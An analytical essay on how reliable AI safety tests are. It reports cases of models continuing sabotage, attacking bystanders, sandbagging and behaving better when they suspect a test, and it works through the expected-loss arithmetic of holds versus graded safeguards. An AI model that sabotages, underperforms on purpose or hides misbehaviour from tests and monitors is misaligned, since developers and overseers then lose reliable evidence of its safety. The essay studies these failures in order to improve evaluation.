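Whether a test detects sabotage can also depend on where the test starts. In separate tests of whether four Claude models would sabotage safety research, AISI found no case in which a model began sabotage unprompted. But in continuation tests, which measure whether a model carries on with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never.

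Asking a model what it would do can't replace observing what it does. In the replays, Mythos 5 needed about four edits before it said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Further edits improved its answers, but it kept attacking just as often. A questionnaire would have shown only that the model understood the situation and judged it correctly.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would bias a test in the same direction. There is little evidence that models do this without being told to. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but gave no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by then, so the lack of evidence is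 somewhat reassuring. It is still limited reassurance, because a model that sandbagged well would look like one that lacked the skill.

### Evaluation awareness

Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, tested before the model's release, considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also describes a case in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

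The 96% measures how often the thought came up, not whether the model believed it or acted differently as a result. Anthropic's figures come closer to showing an effect on behaviour. As cheema recounts, the company had an investigator examine the transcripts of its behavioural audit using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

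Even the 43% figure doesn't show whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much, which is what a company most needs to know. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either, and the complaint seems fair. A test is still useful if it makes a model slightly more polite in 43% of cases, but it is close to useless for detecting sabotage if it suppresses sabotage that often.

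The results for Anthropic's models in AISI's 100 scenarios have the same problem. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for the later Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which is far too large a drop to be noise. But the newer models were also more aware that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. The newer models did both much more often.

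Anthropic's training may have worked, making the newer models less inclined to attack bystanders, or the models may be about as inclined as before but hold back when they suspect they are being tested. Either would produce a low score in the test, and the difference would show only when a customer gives the model a similar task that doesn't look like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. After reading transcripts of the replays, they think greater awareness of being tested may partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record there.

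One way to separate the two readings is to look only at runs in which the model showed no suspicion. This would leave 98 of every 100 runs with Mythos 5, but only 4 with a model that suspects a test 96% of the time. If that model behaved well in all 4, the company would learn very little, because a model that misbehaved in half of such runs would still behave well in all 4 about 6% of the time. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. For one set of case studies, Anthropic's alignment researchers chose transcripts in which the model voiced no suspicion, and Anthropic conceded that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

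More realistic tests are the better remedy, and testers have had some success with them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But that was in April, and later models have been more suspicious. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model so often suspected it was in a simulation.

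Suspicion can also push results the other way, as GPT-6 Astra shows. In AISI's 100 scenarios, it said in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack, so its 32% rate could overstate what it would do on the real internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (AISI, 2026) acknowledges that this may have contributed to some of the bad behaviour but still calls the results concerning. A company can't apply a standard correction for awareness, because suspecting a grader probably lowers the measured rate, suspecting that the environment is fake may raise it, and a model can suspect both in the same run.

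Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing a bad result whenever the model thought the situation was fake, and the July incident supports this advice. Mythos 5 called its target simulated, but the target was a real person. In the replays, it defended this view with bad arguments, such as that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. OpenAI has also reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

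So when a model suspects it is being tested, a bad result deserves more weight than a good one. If the office assistant deleted those three logs because it took the files for props, it may also take real files for props in a customer's office and delete logs there. If it left the other 97 alone because it spotted the test, those 97 results are much weaker evidence of safety than they appear to be.

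### Results that fit both sides of a threshold

A test result can be ambiguous even when it isn't noisy, and biology gives the clearest example. Anthropic's models have enough knowledge to pass most of the biology tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". More questions of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity once a model answers nearly all of them correctly.

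Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Studies of this kind also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, so the results no longer cover the models of most concern. A deployment hold that lasted until the science was settled could continue until after the model had been superseded.

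In such cases Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But it found that "we aren't sure" was a weak argument for persuading other companies or governments to act.

Tests of research ability are also becoming less informative. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed its threshold for automated research. According to Webull, the company said that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in its judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

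METR reviewed that conclusion in November, using a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. It thought the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic had set the threshold below the level of real danger to serve as an early warning.

The disagreement was therefore almost entirely about the trigger, since both sides thought the models carried little catastrophic risk. If crossing the threshold had required a deployment hold, the disagreement would still have determined whether the models could be sold. When the consequence is milder, such as more logging and review, a company can more easily concede the point, as Anthropic did a few days later.

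METR had also criticized the confidence of an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this, though a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is weak. A company that releases models based on safety arguments needs those arguments to fail when the danger is real, and a weak argument may be accepted whether or not the danger is real.

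### What the evidence is worth in combination

Developers base their decisions on more than one test, so criticising tests one at a time can make their position look worse than it is. In the August report, for example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.

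To support the last of these claims, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the alignment tests themselves. It then argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably contain much of what remained.

This kind of argument can be much stronger than its parts. Suppose three checks would each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognizing that it is being tested, the combined figure could be close to 30%. The checks Anthropic relies on are partly independent. The alignment tests depend on the model not realizing it is being tested, but an examination of the training process does not. The evidence from earlier models may have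 the same weakness as the alignment tests, since much of what Anthropic knows about those models came from tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic also has evidence from outside its alignment tests. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

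No set of 100 scenarios can match that coverage. But the search covers only one type of incident, and the company's first attempt, on about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a batch that contained the fourth case. The result also depends on how well an AI reviewer recognises misconduct that the offending model has explained away.

The tests also have some predictive value. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's live exercise and was also the worst of the eight models in the simulated scenarios. AISI designed those scenarios with the incident in mind, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does suggest that a very bad simulation score is worth taking seriously. The evidence for trusting very good scores is much weaker.

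In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the combined case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

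The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. METR had also raised the problem of evaluation awareness earlier in the year, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

For future releases, METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, a company needs capability tests that will show when they can. But Anthropic's models have begun to max out its tests in biology and automated research, two of the areas where it most needs such a warning.

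## Which response is best when a test's error rates are known?

If the office-assistant company knew exactly how often its test was wrong, it could choose a response mostly by arithmetic. It would work out how likely the model is to be dangerous, given the test result, and pick the response with the lowest expected loss. No developer knows its test's error rates exactly, but the calculation is still worth doing because it separates the effect of a weak test from the effects of high stakes and expensive holds.

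The numbers below are illustrative. They are round figures that keep the sums short, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

### What each response costs

Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without restrictions causes L = 100 units of harm, where a unit could be a million dollars. A safe model causes no harm. The expected harm from unrestricted release is therefore Lq, or 10 units when q is 10%.

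A hold prevents all the harm but costs h = 10 units in lost sales and use, whether or not the model is dangerous.

Intermediate safeguards cost c = 2 units, including the nuisance to customers, and their leakage is r = 0.3. Their total cost averages c + rLq, which is 2 + 30q with these numbers, or 5 units when q is 10%.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar method, multiplying a model's expected harm by an "exposure scalar". The scalar is 1 for public access through an online service and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for published weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the protections. They stress that their values are illustrative too.

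If the company could only release or hold, it would hold whenever Lq was more than h, or whenever q was above 10%. Physicians use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill. The primer *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* puts the threshold for treatment at C/(C + B), where C is the cost of treating a healthy person and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. Here, holding a safe model wastes 10 units and holding a dangerous one saves 90, so the threshold is again 10/(10 + 90), or 10%.

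### From a test result to a probability

Before it runs any test, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model of this kind is dangerous. Statisticians call this the prior. Suppose the test flags 70% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 20% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Doctors routinely use tests of about this quality. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an exercise electrocardiogram detects about 70% of patients with coronary artery disease and wrongly flags about 15% of those without it.

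Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 70 of the dangerous models and 180 of the safe ones. Of the 250 flagged models, 70 are dangerous, so q after a flag is 28%. Of the 750 that pass, 30 are dangerous, so q after a pass is 4%.

This is Bayes' rule. If p is the prior, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then after a flag

q = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

and after a pass the same formula applies with 1 − s in place of s and 1 − f in place of f. It is often quicker to work in odds. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, and a flag multiplies them by s/f, which is 3.5. A pass multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is 0.375.

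A flagged model is still probably safe, because safe models are nine times as common as unsafe ones. But a 28% chance of 100 units of harm is too large to ignore.

High sensitivity means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an attack procedure that gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models. If it also gets harmful output from 90% of acceptable ones, the result is no evidence that a model is unsafe. Kaur suggests measuring sensitivity on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that developers often build such models but almost never report the rate. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because that requires a model known to be acceptable.

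The prior is probably the least reliable number here. Physicians can start from published figures on how common a disease is, but *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes their estimates as largely guesswork. A developer has no comparable record of which past models were dangerous.

### When intermediate safeguards are best

Intermediate safeguards have a lower expected loss than release when c + rLq is less than Lq, which means q is above c/((1 − r)L) = 2/70, or 2.9%. They have a lower expected loss than a hold when c + rLq is less than h, which means q is below (h − c)/(rL) = 8/30, or 26.7%. The company should therefore release with safeguards when q is between 2.9% and 26.7%, release freely when q is below that range, and hold when q is above it.

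Engineers solved a similar problem for pattern-recognition systems that can refuse to classify uncertain inputs. C. K. Chow described the best rule for refusing in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Hellman and Raviv (1970) restate the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*: the system should refuse whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below a cut-off, which depends on how bad a refusal is relative to an error. With two classes, this produces three zones. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a refusal is penalized a fifth as much as an error, so the system chooses one class when that class's probability is above 80%, chooses the other when it is below 20%, and refuses in between.

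The company's range is lopsided because its two errors carry very different losses. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to unequal losses, provided that a refusal carries a smaller loss than a wrong decision and a larger one than a right decision. Intermediate safeguards meet that condition here. On a dangerous model, their total loss is 32 units, between 10 for a hold and 100 for release. On a safe model, their loss is 2, between zero for release and 10 for a hold.

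In the medical version of this decision, the middle option is to find out more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derive two probabilities of disease. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one, and order a test only if the probability is between the two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes this as splitting a single treatment threshold in two. The closest equivalent for a developer is a mandatory investigation. If the investigation or the early stage of a staged release also reveals whether the model is dangerous, intermediate safeguards are worth somewhat more than the formula implies, because the company can correct its choice.

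The middle range doesn't always exist. The easiest place to check is q = h/L, where release and a hold both cost h. Intermediate safeguards cost c + rh at that point, so they are best somewhere only if c + rh is less than h, or

c < (1 − r)h

With the numbers here, 2 is well below 7. L has dropped out of the condition, so higher stakes move the range without closing it. Poor safeguards do close it, and with these costs it disappears once leakage reaches 80%. (How much real safeguards leak is a separate question, and a hard one.)

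Now suppose the company has already built most of the protections it needs, so that a hold lasts days and loses it only 2.5 units. Then (1 − r)h is 1.75, less than the 2 units it would lose by using intermediate safeguards, so again they are not the best choice at any value of q. The case for a graded response therefore depends on holds causing large losses.

A more elaborate calculation also favours a middle option. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release of a model with hacking skills as a game between defenders, who fix vulnerabilities, and attackers, who exploit them. The developer can release the model to everyone at once or give defenders early access. In 150 random draws of the uncertain quantities for each new model, early access was the best choice 80% to 95% of the time, with the highest figure for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But the benefit comes from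 the defenders' head start, not from doubt about a test, and the game assumes that attackers have no access during that head start.

### Four tests compared

The table applies the calculation to four tests, from very good to useless, with the same costs and the same 10% prior. Both companies choose the best available response after each result, but one can only release or hold, and the other can also use intermediate safeguards.

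| Sensitivity / false-alarm rate | q after a flag | q after a pass | Expected loss, two options | Expected loss, three options | Best response with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 68% | 0.6% | 1.9 | 1.9 | Hold after a flag, release after a pass |
| 70% / 20% | 28% | 4.0% | 5.5 | 4.9 | Hold after a flag, intermediate safeguards after a pass |
| 70% / 30% | 21% | 4.5% | 6.4 | 5.0 | Intermediate safeguards either way |
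| 50% / 50% | 10% | 10% | 10.0 | 5.0 | Intermediate safeguards either way |

The 70%/20% test flags 25% of models, and a flagged model has a 28% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss for a flagged model is 28 units with release, 2 + 30 × 0.28 = 10.4 with intermediate safeguards, and 10 with a hold, so both companies hold. The other 75% of models pass, and each has a 4% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss for one of these is 4 with release, 2 + 30 × 0.04 = 3.2 with intermediate safeguards, and still 10 with a hold. The company with two options therefore releases, while the company with three adds safeguards. Across all models, the expected loss is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 for the company with two options and 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3.2 = 4.9 for the company with three.

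With the 70%/20% test, both companies treat flagged models the same way. They differ only in how they treat models that pass. One company applies intermediate safeguards to these models, which limits the damage from the 30 dangerous models in every thousand that the test misses. In this case the intermediate safeguards are minimum safeguards, because the company applies them to every model it releases.

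With the best test, the middle option adds nothing. Both results are clear enough that the company either holds or releases without restrictions.

The gap in the bottom row is as large as it can be with these losses, because a middle option helps most when release and a hold have the same expected loss, as they do at the 10% prior. A company with a useless test and only those two options loses 10 units on average whichever it chooses. The gap would be 0.1 at a prior of 3% and 0.5 at a prior of 25%.

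If noise were its only problem, the office-assistant company would be near the top of the table. If its test flags a model for more than 2 bad results in 100, and the true rate of bad results is 5% for a dangerous model and 1% for a safe one, the sensitivity is about 88% and the false-alarm rate about 8%. A flag then raises q to 55%, so the company should hold deployment. But weak elicitation or evaluation awareness could make the true sensitivity much lower.

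### When a test should change nothing

The 70%/30% test is informative, since a flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to 21% and a pass lowers it to about 4.5%. But both probabilities fall between 2.9% and 26.7%, so the company with three options should respond the same way to either result.

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the reduction in expected loss when someone uses a signal in the best possible way. With no test, the company with two options would lose 10 units and the company with three would lose 5. The 70%/20% test is therefore worth 4.5 units to the first company and only 0.1 to the second. The 70%/30% test is worth 3.6 units to the first and nothing to the second.

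A developer that acquires decent intermediate safeguards loses most of its reason to run a mediocre test, because the safeguards protect it, with little sacrifice, against the same uncertainty that the test would have reduced.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the general result behind this, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who can look at free evidence before deciding should never expect to do worse by looking. They should expect to do better if the evidence might change their decision, and equally well if every possible result leads to the same act. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of Good's proof in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version before Good, in an unpublished note.

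Good's result assumes that evidence is free, and safety tests aren't. If the 70%/20% test costs more than 0.1 units to run, the company with three options should skip it. Skyrms also points out that the proof assumes the experiment doesn't alter what is being tested. Striking a match to see whether it is dry would break that assumption. AISI's hacking exercise in July went wrong in a similar way, because a test that reaches the real internet can cause the harm it is supposed to predict.

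For these costs and this prior, a flag justifies a hold only if the test is at least 3.3 times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one. A pass justifies unrestricted release only if a dangerous model is at most 0.26 times as likely to pass as a safe one. The 95%/5% test easily meets both conditions, while the 70%/20% test narrowly meets the first and fails the second.

Doctors face the same situation. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes patients whose chest pain is so typical of heart disease that the probability of disease is 90% before any test. An abnormal exercise electrocardiogram raises it to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at a probability far below 76%, so neither result would change their decision.

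A test that is useless for one decision may still be useful for another. If the prior were 5%, a pass on the 70%/30% test would lower q to 2.2%, and the company could release without restrictions. If the prior were 15%, a flag would raise q to 29%, and the company should hold. The 50%/50% test never changes q, so it is useless however the company weighs the possible outcomes.

The number of safeguard levels also matters. Suppose the company could also choose light safeguards that cost 1 unit and let through half the harm, or heavy ones that cost 4 and let through a tenth. It should then release freely below 2%, use the light safeguards from 2% to 5%, the original ones from 5% to 10%, and the heavy ones from 10% to 60%, and hold only above that. The 70%/30% test is now useful again, because the company can lower its expected loss from 5.0 to 4.2 by using the heavy safeguards after a flag and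 the light ones after a pass. If the company actually knows the error rates, a finely graded response can make use of evidence too weak to help it choose between a few drastic options.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it. A company can go further by calculating q after a flag and after a pass to see whether its response would differ. If it wouldn't, delaying a launch for the result makes no sense, and the money would be better spent on a test that more reliably distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

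Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, found that when there are only two possibilities, tests can be compared entirely by their two kinds of error, here misses and false alarms. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* explains that a test that is more informative in Blackwell's sense gives an expected loss no higher than a less informative test does, whatever the prior and the loss from each outcome. Each test in the table is more informative than the one below it, so the losses can only rise or stay level from top to bottom.

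### Higher stakes

Suppose the harm from a dangerous model is L = 1,000 instead of 100, and nothing else changes. A model that passes the 70%/20% test still has a 4% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss is now 40 units for release, 2 + 300 × 0.04 = 14 for intermediate safeguards, and 10 for a hold, so the company should hold the model even though it passed the test.

The next table shows how the best response to the same two results changes with the stakes.

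| Harm from a dangerous model (L) | Intermediate safeguards are best when q is | After a pass (q = 4%) | After a flag (q = 28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 29% | Release | Release |
| 50 | 5.7% to 53% | Release | Intermediate safeguards |
| 100 | 2.9% to 26.7% | Intermediate safeguards | Hold |
| 1,000 | 0.3% to 2.7% | Hold | Hold |

The test is worthless in the top and bottom rows because its result doesn't change the best response. At L = 10, even a flagged model isn't dangerous enough to justify precautions, and at L = 1,000, even a pass doesn't lower the risk enough to skip them.

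The top row also describes a company that ignores other people's losses. Suppose the harm to society is 100 units, but the company bears only a tenth of it while paying the full cost of any safeguards or hold. The company will calculate with L = 10. Even with a sound test and correct arithmetic, it will release the model after a flag, which gives society an expected loss of 28 units, compared with 10 under a hold.

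At L = 1,000, a pass on the 70%/20% test is not enough to justify release under Kaur's rule. For a choice between release and delay, the rule is to release only when the odds of danger are below one divided by the loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe model relative to the loss from an unnecessary delay. Here, releasing an unsafe model loses 990 units more than holding it would, and an unnecessary hold loses 10, so the ratio is 99. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, so a pass would have to divide them by more than 11. A pass on this test divides them by less than 3.

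Kaur also calculates how much testing this kind of standard requires. In the example, a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Acceptable models misbehave half as often as unsafe ones. If unsafe models misbehave in 1% of trials, the regulator needs at least 915 independent trials without a failure. The number rises to 9,204 if they misbehave in 0.1% of trials, and to 92,097 if they do so in 0.01%. Running 915 trials is quite feasible. But the most catastrophic behaviours may also be the rarest, in which case testing for them would take more trials than anyone can run.

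High stakes also make safeguards better than release after a model passes a very good test. At L = 1,000, a model that passes the 95%/5% test has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss is 5.8 units with release and 3.7 with intermediate safeguards.

Safeguards would have to be much better to replace the hold after a pass on the weaker test. At L = 1,000 and q = 4%, leakage must fall below 20% for intermediate safeguards to be better than a hold, and if q is 10% it must fall below 8%. Anterola and colleagues use a different method and get a stricter figure for cyberattacks. Under their central assumptions, restricting access to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to roughly 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They offer this as a target for auditors to check and do not suggest that any existing scheme meets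 it.

### Why another option can't hurt on paper

In the table of four tests, the company with three options never does worse than the company with two, because each picks the response with the lowest expected loss. For any value of q, the lowest of three losses can't be higher than the lowest of two of them, so the same holds for the average over flags and passes.

The same argument applies to any added option, including a hold, so it doesn't prove that graded responses are better than holds. A company that could only release or use intermediate safeguards would lose 3.6 units with the 95%/5% test, and adding a hold would reduce that to 1.9. Adding a hold would reduce the loss by only 0.1 with the 70%/20% test, and not at all with the two weaker tests. Holds are therefore most valuable to a company with good tests, while intermediate safeguards are most valuable to one with poor tests.

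The argument also assumes that the company uses each option only when it is the best one. Skyrms states the corresponding assumption for Good's theorem and gives the example of a compulsive loser who reasons correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst act. A management team that always prefers the compromise would violate the assumption in a more ordinary way. If such a team had the 95%/5% test and used intermediate safeguards after every flag, it would lose 3.6 units, almost twice as much as a company with no compromise available.

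The probabilities also have to be right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which in practice nobody does. If the company believes its test has a sensitivity of 95% when the true figure is 70%, it will confidently choose the wrong response, and the extra option may or may not make the mistake less harmful.

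Sometimes the company won't have a single probability for q. Its staff might agree only that q is between 2% and 30%, and with L = 100, each of the three responses is best for some value in that range. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide, so they may prefer not to run even a free test.

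## Which response loses less when the test is worse than believed?

A company that overrates its test can lose just as much with three options as with two. Suppose the office-assistant company believes that its test flags 95% of dangerous models and only 5% of safe ones. One model in ten is dangerous, and the losses are the same as before: 100 units for releasing a dangerous model, 10 for a hold, and 2 for intermediate safeguards with 30% leakage. Given these beliefs, the company should hold after a flag and release without restrictions after a pass, whether or not it has a middle option. It expects to lose 1.9 units per model.

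The test's true sensitivity is 30%, because most dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The false-alarm rate is still 5%, because safe models have no dangerous behaviour to conceal. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 30 of the 100 dangerous ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones. The company holds those 75, which loses 750 units, and releases the other 925, including 70 dangerous models that cause 7,000 units of harm. The average loss is 7.75 units per model, about four times what the company expects.

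The company loses 7.75 units whether or not it has intermediate safeguards, because it never uses them. It thinks a model that passes the test has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, when the true chance is 7.6%, and 0.6% is too low to justify any precaution.

Developers are unlikely to notice the mistake from the results. The bad test flags 75 models in 1,000, while the good one would flag 140. A developer that tests ten models a year would expect about one flag either way, and if it did notice a drop in flags, it might well conclude that its models had become safer.

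In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer find the same overconfidence in five developers' frameworks. They add the missing qualifications to the companies' own sentences, for instance changing Google DeepMind's reference to models "reaching" a critical capability level to models "assessed as" reaching it. They credit Anthropic with acknowledging that it can't fully trust any test, but conclude that none of the five adequately allows for tests missing a dangerous capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions reviewed, but the criticism still applies to any rule that starts a safeguard only when a test finds something.

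### Safeguards after a pass

Now suppose the company makes its intermediate safeguards the minimum for every model that passes. It still holds flagged models, which is right because 40% of them are dangerous even with the bad test. The 75 holds still account for 750 units of loss. The safeguards on the other 925 models add 1,850 units, and the 70 missed models now cause 30 units of harm each, or 2,100 in total. The average loss per model falls from 7.75 units to 4.70.

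If the test is as good as the company believes, most of this effort is wasted. Only 5 of the 860 models that pass are dangerous, and the company loses 3.27 units per model instead of 1.90.

Minimum safeguards therefore work like insurance. They add 1.37 units to the loss if the test is good and save 3.05 if it is bad. If w is the chance that the test is bad, they are worth having when

3.05w > 1.37(1 − w)

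which means when w is above 1.37/4.42, or about 31%. Given how often recent models suspect that they are being tested, a 31% chance doesn't seem far-fetched. Cheaper safeguards would need much less doubt to justify them. If they cost 1 unit instead of 2, the break-even would be about 11%.

The company can consider a range of sensitivities, not just 95% and 30%. As long as the false-alarm rate stays the same, the expected loss changes linearly with sensitivity, so only the average of the company's estimates matters. Minimum safeguards lower the expected loss if that average is below about 75%. A company that thought every sensitivity from 50% to 95% equally likely would have an average of 72.5%, so it should use them.

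### When the safeguards fail along with the test

This calculation assumes that the safeguards work as well on the models the test misses as on those it catches. They may not, because a dangerous model that can recognise a test might also recognise a monitor and hide its behaviour from both. Such failures would change the result considerably, and the next section covers how often they happen with real monitors.

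Suppose leakage is 0.9 for the missed models. Each of the 70 then causes 90 units of harm, or 6,300 in total, and the company's average loss rises to 8.90, compared with 7.75 if it released models without restrictions after a pass. The safeguards prevent only 0.70 units of harm per model tested, while adding 1.85 units of other losses. With this test, they are worth having only if leakage for missed models is below about 0.74.

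The company would have trouble finding this out. To measure leakage, it needs dangerous models to try the safeguards on, and the ones it knows about are mostly those its test caught. Leakage on those models is 30%. But the company holds flagged models, so the safeguards matter only for the dangerous models that passed, and it can't identify those.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven methods of making models safe against seven ways they could fail. They find that the three methods that are easiest to adopt could fail in almost all the same ways, including through deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Their comparison is tentative and leaves out safety tests and monitoring, so it supports the general worry that safeguards fail together but doesn't show to what extent tests and monitors do.

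They also argue that a less reliable protection can be more valuable if it fails for different reasons than the test does. The office-assistant company could replace its safeguards with ones that let through half the harm from every dangerous model, whether or not the test flagged it. These would let through more harm from flagged models (50% instead of 30%), but with the bad test, the company would lose 6.10 units instead of 8.90. Limits on which files the assistant can open might work like this, because they don't depend on anyone recognising bad behaviour.

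Running more tests may not help either. Kaur points out that if a model uses the same strategy in every evaluation once it infers it is being tested, all the results together can't reveal more about its safety than that strategy allows.

Shared failure is the strongest argument against relying on tiers. A company can roughly estimate how much other drawbacks, such as the burden on customers, reduce the appeal of safeguards. But a shared weakness makes safeguards fail on the very models for which the company needs them, while its measurements still look fine. A hold works even if the model deceives perfectly, because customers can't be harmed by a model they don't have. But if the hold starts only when the test flags a model, it fails whenever the test does. The argument therefore favours holding models that have passed, which is much more expensive.

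Holding every model makes sense only at higher stakes. With L = 100, it loses 10 units, more than any of the results above. With L = 1,000, it still loses 10, while using minimum safeguards after a pass loses 4.62 if the test is good, 23.6 if it is bad, and 65.6 if it is bad and the safeguards fail with it. At these stakes, holding every model is better once the chance of a bad test exceeds 28% if the safeguards work independently of the test, or 9% if they fail with it.

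### Choosing without knowing the error rates

The company may have no sensible way to estimate the probability that its test is bad. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out three rules for choosing in such cases.

The oldest rule is to assign probabilities anyway and pick the response with the lowest average loss. Under minimax, the company picks the response whose largest possible loss is smallest. Under minimax regret, it picks the response whose largest regret is smallest. A response's regret is its loss minus the loss from the response the company would have chosen had it known the truth.

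The table gives the losses for five policies with L = 100.

| Policy | Test as good as believed | Bad test, safeguards work | Bad test, safeguards fail with it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold after a flag, release after a pass | 1.90 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 3.05 |
| Hold after a flag, safeguards after a pass | 3.27 | 4.70 | 8.90 | 1.37 |
| Safeguards after a flag, release after a pass | 3.63 | 8.05 | 8.05 | 3.35 |
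| Safeguards whatever the result | 5.00 | 5.00 | 9.20 | 3.10 |
| Hold whatever the result | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.10 |

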